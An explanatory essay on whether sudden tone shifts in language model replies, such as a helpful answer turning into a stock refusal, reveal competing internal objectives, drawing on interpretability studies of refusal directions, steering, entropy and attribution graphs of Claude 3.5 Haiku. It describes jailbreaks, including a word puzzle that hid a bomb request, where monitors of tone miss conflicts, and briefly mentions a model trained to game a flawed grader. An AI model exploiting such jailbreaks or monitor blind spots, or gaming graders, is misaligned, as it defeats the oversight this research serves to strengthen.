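# Sudden Changes of Tone in Language Model Output as Signs of Conflicting Objectives

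## The claim, and what would count as evidence

Large language models produce text one small piece at a time, and the chat assistants built on them usually write in a consistent style throughout a conversation. Occasionally the style changes abruptly, as when a friendly explanation gives way to a stock refusal or an English answer continues in another language. Such a change seems to reflect something about the computation behind the text. Researchers can now check this in some models by looking inside them and altering what they find.

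In an invented example, a man locked out of his garden shed asks an assistant how to get the padlock off. The reply starts, "Ugh, and on a Sunday too. If it's one of those cheap brass ones, you're in luck." It then continues, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that request. Please contact a licensed professional." The man typed nothing in between. The claim examined here is that a switch like this shows competing objectives. An objective here means a result or behaviour that training has made the model tend to produce, whether or not the model has any conscious aim. According to the claim, training gave the model tendencies both to help and to refuse, both were active when the sentence about brass padlocks ended, and the tone changed at the point where the tendency to refuse became stronger.

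That explanation fits the padlock reply well, but so do others. A separate filter may have cut the answer off, or the training data may have contained similar breaks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a real case like the second, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages and researchers found training data that caused it.

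### Measuring a change of tone

A text's register is its vocabulary, formality, grammatical person and set phrases, as distinct from its content. "Ugh, and on a Sunday too" and "I regret to hear of your difficulty" carry much the same message in different registers. A register shift is an abrupt change of register within one response or between neighbouring responses. Stock language is wording that recurs almost unchanged across responses to many different prompts, such as "I can't assist with that request". Shifts and stock language often occur together, but an angry outburst is a shift without stock language, and an assistant can open every answer with "Great question!" without changing register.

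The simplest way to measure a shift is to count words. A program slides a window along the text, counts interjections, pronouns, formal vocabulary and similar features, and looks for a jump. Another method compares each sentence with a list of known templates, which would catch the padlock refusal but miss any formula not on the list. A third method uses token entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Entropy is low inside a set phrase because each word makes the next easy to predict. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, while the other two need only the text. Registers differ by degree, so the designer of a detector has to choose how large a jump counts as a shift.

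### How one token follows another

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each list; current models are far larger. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats.

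Suppose that after "you're in luck." the probabilities are 0.60 for "They", 0.12 for "Just", 0.25 for "Sorry" and 0.03 for everything else combined. "They" and "Just" lead into advice about padlocks, and "Sorry" leads into a refusal. Of a hundred replies that reached this full stop, about 72 would continue with the advice and about 25 would become refusals. After "Sorry, but I can't", the rest of the formula is close to certain. One random draw therefore determines whether the tone changes, and the model's internal state at the full stop is the same in all hundred replies.

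### Three things that people call conflict

The word "conflict" can refer to a conflict in the prompt, in the training or in the computation, and people arguing about tone can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

Demands in a prompt conflict when no answer can satisfy them all. In one example from *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) calls for at least ten sentences, and the user asks for fewer than five. Anyone can see this conflict by reading the prompt, without examining the model's internals.

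Two trained behaviours clash when a situation calls for both. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed this as an explanation for why models still produced harmful text after safety training. It used the term "competing objectives" for cases in which a model's capabilities and safety goals conflict. It also proposed a different cause, "mismatched generalization", in which safety training fails to extend to a domain where the model is capable. In that case the tendency to refuse never comes into play, so no objectives compete. The same visible failure can therefore have either cause. The hypothesis was also meant to explain why safety training fails, whereas treating a change of tone as a sign of competition means reasoning back from a visible effect to one of its possible causes.

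Written rules can build such conflicts into training. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that set one principle against another and gave them to twelve models. In more than 70,000 of them, some models favoured a value that others opposed. The researchers also found that in OpenAI's published rules for its models, the principle of assuming good intentions often contradicts the safety restrictions. They argue that the training signal becomes mixed when rules leave such a conflict unresolved. However, their evidence is differences between models' answers, and they accept that gaps in the rules may not be the only cause. A mixed signal could also produce a model that flatly refuses every padlock question and has no active tendency to help.

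Internal conflict means that two tendencies active at the same point in the text favour incompatible continuations. This is narrower than a clash in the prompt, which does not always produce it. Zeng gave 120,000 prompts with contradictory instructions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and measured how far the words of each instruction raised or lowered the score of the answer's first token. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the two instructions pushed that score in opposite directions in 25.61% of cases. When the prompt presented one demand as the majority's practice and the other as a minority's, the figure was 16.42%. These figures probably understate the conflict, because the instructions may conflict only later in the answer. An answer about Star Wars, for example, can begin with the same word whether it will run to four sentences or twelve. The figures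 are still a good reason not to treat a contradictory prompt as proof of internal conflict.

### What would show internal conflict

One kind of evidence is that the model's probability is split between the competing responses. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) describes two ways to measure this split. The "logit view" allows the model two answer tokens and compares their probabilities. In the padlock example, comparing "They" with "Sorry" gives a refusal probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.60), or about 29%. The "sampling view" draws many free responses and uses a second model to sort them into harmful action, refusal and neither.

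A low harm rate can look like firm refusal when most responses neither cause harm nor refuse. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 6 are harmful, 14 refuse and 80 do neither. The harm rate is 6%, but 30% of the 20 responses that either cause harm or refuse are harmful. In simulated office tasks with the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, low harm rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision.

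Repeated sampling finds many requests that a model handles inconsistently. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests did not get the same verdict every time. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Some of this variation is noise from the model that judged the responses. Of one model's 81 changed verdicts at temperature zero, at least 9 came only from the judge. Inconsistent responses also don't necessarily mean that objectives conflict. A model asked to call a coin toss may say heads on some runs and tails on others without any such conflict. The most unstable requests in Larsen's set concerned copyright, where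 training may simply have left the rule vague.

A matched pair of prompts helps to separate these possibilities. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-chat models to answer truthfully in one word while avoiding a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", these instructions conflict when the forbidden word is "California" but not when it is "Florida". Across their dataset, forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold on average compared with forbidding a wrong one. They then copied parts of the computation from the run with a conflict into the run without one. In the smallest model, copying 35 of 1,057 components was enough to reproduce the full suppression. Since the prompts differ only in the forbidden word, general uncertainty does not easily explain the effect.

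Researchers can also track the scores of both candidates through a model's layers. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The scores for "Apple" and "Google" both rose from layer to layer, and the false answer scored clearly higher after the fifth. It finished with the higher score in 96% of 10,000 prompts. GPT-2 had no safety training, so this conflict was between recalling a fact and copying from the prompt. To support the claim about the padlock reply, researchers would therefore have to show both that internal conflict lay behind the shift and that the conflict was between helping and refusing.

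In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard for conflict, requiring the model to represent two competing answers equally strongly at once. At each position in the text, they find the shares of layers, *a* and *b*, from which they can decode each answer, and compute *a* × *b* × (1 − |*a* − *b*|). Shares of 0.8 and 0.8 score 0.64, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.018. The looser definition given above also counts the second case as conflict if the weaker tendency is active, so a low score does not rule out conflict in that sense.

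### Directions, probes and steering

Probabilities show the result of a model's computation. To find the tendencies that led to it, researchers study activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction is a line in that space along which some property, such as readiness to refuse, increases. Researchers usually find a direction by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. A feature is a recurring component of activations that researchers can link to a recognisable concept, such as locks or apologies.

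A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Zeng trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which of two contradictory instructions the answer would obey. The probes scored above 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result is useful for a monitor, which only has to flag a possible conflict, but it is weaker as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a probe may pick up information that later layers never use, or something that merely tends to accompany the property.

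Steering tests whether a direction or feature affects the output by adding it to the activations during generation or removing it. If removing the refusal direction at the full stop turned "Sorry" into advice about brass padlocks, that would be good evidence that readiness to refuse had caused the break and that the model would otherwise have continued helpfully. The experiment needs a control, however, because a strong enough intervention can change almost any output. In one of Zeng's two set-ups, a random vector of the same length as the real one also shortened the answers once it was strong enough.

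Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues got a cleaner result when they amplified the answer that a model had not chosen. The balance of scores moved the intended way in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and injecting noise had no similar effect. However, a shift in the balance does not always change the answer. Even a changed answer is limited evidence. Barez and colleagues warn that one intervention can disturb several features at once, and that a direction found in one setting may fail in another.

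### Four possible outcomes

With a measure of tone and a separate measure of internal conflict, every response falls into one of four cells.

| | Internal conflict | No internal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Register shift** | The claim holds | False alarm |
| **No register shift** | Miss | Ordinary text |

Conflicting objectives and changes of tone have to be measured independently. Anyone who infers the conflict from the change of tone has assumed that the two occur together instead of testing whether they do.

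Reliability depends on both false alarms and misses, since a monitor could avoid all misses by flagging every response, or all false alarms by flagging none, and be useless either way. If false alarms are common, a change in tone is weak evidence that objectives were competing, and if misses are common, an even tone is weak evidence that they were not, which is the conclusion a safety team would most like to draw. Making the detector more sensitive to small changes of register reduces the misses that come from subtle shifts but produces more false alarms.

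Greater sensitivity cannot help when the text contains no shift. In the padlock example, roughly three in four replies continue cheerfully about brass locks, although "Sorry" had the same 0.25 probability after the same full stop in each of them. If that probability came from an active tendency to refuse, a detector that uses only the finished text would miss it in all of these replies, whereas one with access to the probabilities could detect it.

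## Claude 3.5 Haiku: a refusal that waited for the end of a sentence

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produced a reply that broke in much the same way as the fictional padlock reply. When a user openly asked it how to make a bomb, it refused from the first word. When a word puzzle hid the topic, the model solved the puzzle, wrote one sentence that began to answer, and then continued, "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal workings to find out why the refusal came so late and at that exact point. They found competing tendencies behind the break, but these had been competing since well before the tone changed.

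### How an attribution graph works

Their main tool was the attribution graph, a map of the steps that lead from the words of a prompt to one chosen output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. A language model consists mainly of attention, which moves information between token positions, and blocks called MLPs, which process the information at each position. A single neuron in an MLP can respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for the MLPs. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million units, called features, and only a hundred or so are active at any one token. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

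To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers run the model, record where attention moved information, and hold that pattern fixed. The influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The influences on a feature or an output word add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three features connect to the word "However". A "new sentence" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5, a "harmful request" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.6, and a third feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of −0.4. Their contributions are 2.0, 1.8 and −0.8, which raise the score of "However" by 3.0 in total. Without the "new sentence" feature, the total would be 1.0.

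Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

Two gaps in the method matter for Haiku's refusals. The substitute does not reproduce the model's computation exactly, and the difference enters the graph as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The graph also includes the information that attention carried between tokens, but not why attention carried it. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the real model, and the researchers test it by steering that model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Their study is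 good evidence that a mechanism can exist, but it doesn't show how common the mechanism is.

### Before the model had written the topic

The open request was the baseline. Features for "bomb" and "make" together activated features for making a bomb. Those activated features for dangerous requests, and then a group of features for harmful requests and refusals. That group raised the score of "I", the word Haiku usually starts a refusal with.

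The graph suggests that several separate computations each promoted part of the puzzle's hidden word, and that their results combined only in the output probabilities. No feature for the finished word took part, so the model doesn't seem to have detected the danger internally and answered anyway. It also had roughly a 10% chance of misspelling the word, which would be odd if it had already represented the word as a whole. So nothing activated the refusal features until the topic appeared in the text.

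The appearance of the topic word did not trigger a refusal either. Lindsey and colleagues found two features active on that word that were plausibly related to harmful requests, but they reached only about 30% and 10% of their levels when the request was made openly. The next few words came mostly from copying and grammar. Their explanation is that the model had represented the topic and the user's desire for instructions, but had not combined them into a request for instructions on making the thing.

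They tested this by amplifying a "making a bomb" feature on the topic word to ten times the level it reached later in the reply. The harmful-request features became active, and the model could then refuse immediately. They also amplified features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally. This raised the chance of refusal from almost nothing to 6%, but didn't make it the most likely outcome at any strength, which suggests that the specific meaning mattered. But a tenfold boost is far outside the normal range, so the experiment shows that the connection exists without showing that ordinary activity would have been enough to use it.

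The start of the forbidden answer therefore shows little sign of internal conflict. It looks more like what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization, since safety training seems not to have covered requests posed as this kind of puzzle.

### Conflict in the middle of a sentence

The model began its answer by restating the request in its own words. At those words, the "making a bomb" features rose to roughly 80% of their baseline level and activated the harmful-request features. The restatement supplied a link that had been missing when the model processed the puzzle.

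From this point, the model had a tendency to refuse and a much stronger one to complete the explanation it had started. The chance that the next word would be "I", followed by a refusal, was about 5%, though slight variations of the puzzle made refusal likely at this same point. One word later, after the verb that began the instructions, about 30% of continuations finished the sentence with a vague phrase and a clause declining to say more.

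After the next word, "specific", the chance of backing out almost vanished. The researchers checked by hand each plausible alternative word at each later position. In every case the model was very likely to continue until a full stop ended the sentence or a comma ended the clause. These percentages come from one prompt, so they can't be used to estimate how often answers turn into refusals in general. Like the padlock example, they show that a sentence can read smoothly while a tendency to refuse is active.

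Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025) includes the same puzzle with one word changed, so that it asked how to detect a bomb. Haiku answered in full, so the break depended on what the user wanted to do, and neither the puzzle nor the topic was enough to cause it.

It is less clear what the refusal was competing with. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a tension between safety mechanisms and grammatical coherence, though someone who read the reply would probably suppose that a safety rule had overcome a tendency to help the user. Features that favour correct grammar and consistency kept the sentence going after the harmful-request features had become active. Finishing a sentence properly counts as an objective here because training made the model tend to do it, though it is a more modest objective than helpfulness.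 Lindsey and colleagues also write of competing circuits for complying and refusing, and their experiments do not cleanly separate a tendency to comply from a tendency to finish the sentence.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports parallel mechanisms, some cooperating and some competing, in almost every prompt studied. If most replies involve some competition and most keep an even tone, competition alone cannot explain why the tone breaks.

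### "However" or "I"

The refusal came when the sentence ended. In the graph for "However", the harmful-request features and "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops and similar tokens, together raised the score of a contrasting word.

A second group of refusal features lowered the score of "However" and promoted "I", the blunt opening that Haiku used for the open request. Two ways of refusing therefore competed at the full stop, one that acknowledged the sentence just written and one that ignored it. This competition determined the exact wording of the shift but had little to do with whether the model would refuse.

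Lindsey and colleagues tested the role of the "new sentence" features by holding them at zero in two versions of the experiment. In the first, they froze attention, so the model moved information between tokens exactly as it had in the original run. "However" mostly disappeared, and the model refused directly. In the second, they let attention change in response to the intervention, and the model kept answering the forbidden request.

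With attention frozen, the features could affect the next word only through the other connections, and they mainly affected whether that word was "However" or "I". When attention was free to change, switching the features off also changed which earlier information reached the current position, and the model no longer refused. The features therefore seem to matter most through attention, which the graph leaves out. The start of a sentence may prompt the model to gather information about the request from earlier tokens, but the experiment did not trace what attention carried.

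Other findings about Haiku suggest that sentence ends may have a special role. The model often stores important information on punctuation and line breaks. Its harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks between a user's message and the reply. In a rhyming couplet, features for candidate rhymes were active on the line break before the second line, and steering them had an effect only at that token. According to Anthropic's April notes, one of Haiku's ten most frequently active features responds to possible ends of sentences or clauses, and another responds to places where a sentence is unlikely to end.

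*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to attention. It breaks down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. Its examples include repeated names, antonyms and multiple-choice questions. Researchers could use the same approach to test what the "new sentence" features do in this refusal. The approach has also spread beyond Anthropic. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

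The change of tone in the Haiku reply did mark an internal conflict, which supports the claim about tone. The evidence includes split probabilities, active features, steering and a matched prompt, as well as the text. But the conflict began while the model was restating the request, and the tone changed only after the sentence was complete. A monitor that took "However" as the start of the conflict would detect it most of a sentence late, after the model had already written the forbidden material.

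### Sentence boundaries in other models

The timing of Haiku's refusal fits a wider pattern in where text can change course. Much of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that the highest-entropy tokens in that working are often connecting words such as "however", "wait" and "thus", while the lowest-entropy tokens tend to complete a word or phrase already begun. Haiku's options similarly narrowed inside the sentence and opened again at its end.

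In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at paragraph breaks in wrong solutions to competition maths problems. In four reasoning models, average entropy just after a break was between 0.60 and 0.99, compared with 0.27 to 0.41 elsewhere. Breaks made up 2% to 3.2% of positions, but 18% to 35% of the positions with the highest entropy were within two tokens of a break.

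However, high entropy can occur without conflict, since a paragraph of algebra can begin in several equally good ways. It makes sense for a monitor to look for register shifts at the start of sentences and paragraphs, but finding one there is weak evidence of anything unusual, because harmless changes of direction start there too. Lindsey and colleagues describe another case, in which a different model inserted unrequested advice just after completing an answer. Marks and colleagues had trained that model in earlier work to get high scores from a flawed grader.

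A word that signals a change of course is not always followed by one. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) traced "wait" and similar hesitation words in a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Of the features that capture what reasoning training had changed, about 2.5% were both necessary and sufficient for these words. Removing those features cut the length of responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks, so many of the hesitations had evidently not been correcting anything. Similarly, Jeon and colleagues found that inserting "Wait" into a model's own failed working barely improved its chance of reaching the right answer, whereas the same text in a new user message did help. Harmful-request features were active behind Haiku's "However", but a reader could not have known that from the word alone.

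Reasoning models also differ from Haiku in when they determine whether to refuse. A chat model without written reasoning normally does so before its first word, as Haiku did with the open request. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open reasoning models. They sampled five chains of reasoning for each prompt and five answers for each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers from different chains, so the reasoning influenced whether the model refused.

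They then looked at prompts where the chain of thought changed the outcome, regenerating the rest of the text after each sentence of reasoning. In a distilled model (one trained on a larger model's outputs), the first sentence often settled the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome became fixed more gradually. If a reasoning model resolves a conflict before it answers, the answer may be an ordinary refusal or an ordinary reply, and a monitor that reads only the answer would have no shift to detect. Haiku's mid-answer turn may therefore be a poor guide to newer models.

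### A refusal that misdescribed the question

While looking for a comparison for the puzzle, the researchers tried a less disguised prompt that spelled out the topic word in separate letters, and Haiku refused at once. They had expected this refusal to work like the one for the open request, but they report in Anthropic's April notes that the graph for this refusal contained no features specific to making a bomb, and that the word "make" had hardly any influence.

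The graph implied that replacing "make" with "detect" would not change the outcome, and it did not. Haiku answered the harmless question about detecting a bomb with "I do not provide advice about creating explosives or weapons", almost word for word its reply to the harmful version. When the same question used normal spelling, Haiku gave ordinary safety advice. In another test, Haiku gave the same sentence in reply to a short question about detection with only the topic word spelled out, and added that a user with thoughts of violence should speak to a counsellor. Its refusal of the open request to make a bomb included a similar suggestion.

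A graph for the word "creating" suggests why the description was wrong. The model had already written "I do not provide", so the sentence needed an object. Features for the topic combined with features for naming something harmful that the assistant would refuse, and making bombs fits both. Grammar prolonged the refusal here, as it had prolonged the answer in the puzzle reply.

Two steering experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers set the features for saying "bomb" to minus ten times their original activation. The features for saying "making" fell to 1% of their original level, and the refusal continued with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups", which Claude does refuse but which is unrelated to bombs. In the second, they applied the same suppression to the features for an assistant refusing. The "making" features became inactive, and the sentence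 continued with "bomb detection", which describes the question correctly but is not a topic Claude normally refuses. As the account predicts, each intervention removed one influence on the sentence and left the other. However, both experiments used strong interventions on a single prompt, and they explain only how the sentence got its object.

The researchers do not explain why the model refused in the first place. A "bomb" feature promoted several of the harmful-request features, but it was more active on the normally spelled question, which Haiku answered. The researchers traced the harmful-request features further back and mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the spelled-out word resembles disguised requests that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would confirm this. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a garbled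 request for malware, where nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Anthropic describes the April notes as preliminary and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

This refusal is best described as a misfire. Harmful-request features were active although the request was harmless, and the stock sentence that followed misdescribed the request. The refusal may also be a false alarm in the stricter sense, but the researchers did not measure whether a tendency to answer was competing with it. Either way, a monitor that took the stock sentence at face value would report that someone was trying to build a weapon when they had asked how to recognise one.

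## Stock refusals: the internal direction behind them and the entropy of their wording

Stock refusals are the easiest register shifts to detect because their wording barely varies. Researchers have found a direction in models' activations that is associated with refusing, and have measured the entropy of models' word predictions during refusals. Both the direction and the entropy can show that a model is refusing, but they show much less about whether another objective was competing with the refusal.

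### Finding and reading the direction

A refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

r = μ − ν

Here μ and ν are the model's average activations, at one layer and one token position, on requests it refuses and requests it answers, respectively. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which was close to comparing refused requests with answered ones because the models refused nearly all harmful requests and seldom refused harmless ones. They took the activations at the template tokens, which separate the user's message from the reply. Each layer and position gave one candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on another 32 instructions of each kind.

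To read the direction in a new activation x, divide r by its own length, which gives a vector r̂ of length 1, and project x onto it:

reading = r̂ · x = r̂₁x₁ + r̂₂x₂ + …

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers. The activations average (5, 4) on requests to break into other people's sheds, which the model refuses, and (2, 0) on requests about painting sheds, which it answers. Then r = (3, 4), with length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The average reading is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 for the refused requests and 1.2 for the answered ones. A request about the user's own padlock, at (4, 2), has a reading of 4.0. This is slightly closer to the refused average than to the answered one, so the model might well refuse the request.

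The same vector can steer a model. Adding r to the painting average moves it from (2, 0) to (5, 4), where the refused requests lie. When Arditi and colleagues did this with real activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B normally answered a question about the health benefits of yoga with a list, but with the direction added it declined, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Refusals of harmful requests also depended on the direction.

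These results established that one direction had a large causal effect on refusal. However, the main refusal score came from a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", so it measured stock language more directly than any decision behind it. The harmful instructions were also both more dangerous than the harmless ones and more likely to be refused, so a direction drawn from that contrast could track either property.

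### A model can refuse what it represents as harmless

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They checked whether the activations for these instructions were closer to those for refused harmful instructions or to those for answered harmless ones.

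The activations grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, so a harmless request that the model went on to refuse still lay near the other harmless requests. But at the last template token, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same request lay near the refused ones.

They also steered the models, because grouping alone can't show what a direction does. They took a harmless instruction, added a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence, because a push towards refusing would not explain it. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret, since such a push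 might favour that word anyway.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in a very different model, Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The English harm direction had a cosine of about 0.9 with those for five Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at any layer. The model therefore represented harm in much the same way in every language, and its uneven refusals across languages arose later in the computation. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable and describes a training method that ties them together.

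Because of this separation, a stock refusal doesn't show that the model represented the request as dangerous, let alone that it did so while also tending to help. Looking for stock refusals could also miss conflicts, because a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 recognised 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. But representing harm is different from tending to refuse, so these jailbreaks would involve internal conflict only if some tendency to refuse also remained active.

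### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. A text-only assistant can't call a locksmith, and it can't act on "Open the other one" without knowing what the other one is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into 11 sets of prompts. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice. The other five cover abilities the model lacks, questions that treat it as human, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

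The direction for each set was computed from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that did not, in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 66 to 53 degrees), and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety and policy directions were closer to each other than to the directions for missing abilities and unclear requests.

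Despite these angles, steering along most of the directions made the models refuse nearly every prompt, harmful or harmless. Steering Gemma along the direction for questions that treat the model as human made it refuse every harmful prompt in a test set and 97% of the harmless ones. The direction for incomplete requests had the weakest effect, with Qwen-7B-Chat refusing only about half of the prompts of each kind.

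The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. Steering along the incomplete-request direction produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction for human questions produced reminders that the model was not a person. Other directions produced moral judgments, professional disclaimers or legal warnings.

Joad and colleagues then broke the activations into features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few recurring components. A small core of features recurred across the 11 sets, while a longer list appeared in only one or a few and went with a particular style or subject, such as blunt "I don't understand" replies or legal disclaimers. Directions rebuilt from the refusal features alone had cosine similarities of roughly 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. This suggests that whether a model refuses depends largely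 on the shared core, and the register of the refusal depends partly on the other features.

The core does not account for all refusals. When the researchers removed the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear, beyond their abilities or addressed to a human. The single direction of 2024 is therefore best seen as a good summary of safety refusals in the models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models much larger than theirs, where the parts may separate further.

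### What a high reading shows

A high reading on a refusal direction shows that the model is in a state that usually leads to a refusal, but this can happen without a conflicting objective. The model may have little tendency to answer the request, may lack the ability to do so, or may have misunderstood a harmless question.

The two-number example shows why the reading can't separate these cases. A projection keeps only the part of an activation that lies along r̂. The activations (5, 4) and (9, 1) both have a refusal reading of 6.2. Suppose that a tendency to help lies along the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r̂. Its reading is 1.6 for the first activation and 6.6 for the second. The second refusal therefore competes with a much stronger tendency to help, but a monitor that measured only the refusal direction would give both refusals the same reading.

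A middling reading on the refusal direction would not establish a conflict, because it could come from a request unlike any in the training sets. Researchers would also need to find a second direction for the competing tendency, get high readings on both, and run steering experiments to show that each direction pushes the model towards the corresponding continuation.

Some probes may detect only the stock phrase that is about to appear. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined responses in which Qwen3-1.7B either admitted that it did not know something or gave a wrong answer. A probe on a late layer separated the two well, but the ten tokens its direction most favoured were all versions of the word "as". Nearly all of the model's admissions opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe had picked up that opening. Such a probe could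 give a monitor slightly earlier warning of a register shift, but it would provide little information about the cause.

### Calculating entropy

The formula for token entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a refusal opening has a probability of 0.99 and one alternative has 0.01, then H = −(0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01) = 0.010 + 0.046, or about 0.06 nats. If refusing and answering are equally likely, at 0.5 each, H = ln 2, or about 0.69.

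Real refusals can come close to the first case. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying chat agents, reports first-token probabilities for Llama-3 8B Instruct. "I" had an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless requests, "Here", had only 0.26.

High entropy does not necessarily indicate conflict. A model that can begin a helpful answer in four equally likely ways has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. This is twice the entropy of an even split between refusing and answering, although all four openings lead to help.

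In the padlock reply, the probabilities at the full stop were 0.60 for "They", 0.12 for "Just", 0.25 for "Sorry" and 0.03 for everything else. If we count everything else as a single token, the entropy is 1.01 nats. "They" and "Just" both lead into advice, and combining them into one outcome with a probability of 0.72 lowers the entropy to 0.69 nats. The difference of 0.32 nats came from the choice between two ways of giving the same advice.

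Grouping tokens by the kind of reply they lead to therefore gives a better measure of a divided choice. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a simple version that adds up the first-token probabilities of a fixed list of refusal openings. Someone has to write the list by hand, and the method would miss a refusal with an unlisted opening.

### Confident refusals and uncertain compliance

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the entropy of safe refusals and harmful replies from four chat models tested on 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Entropy was averaged over all the tokens in each reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean was 0.477 for safe replies and 1.161 for harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gap, with means of 0.651 and 1.016. Entropy started low and stayed low in safe refusals, while in harmful replies it was higher and varied more from token to token.

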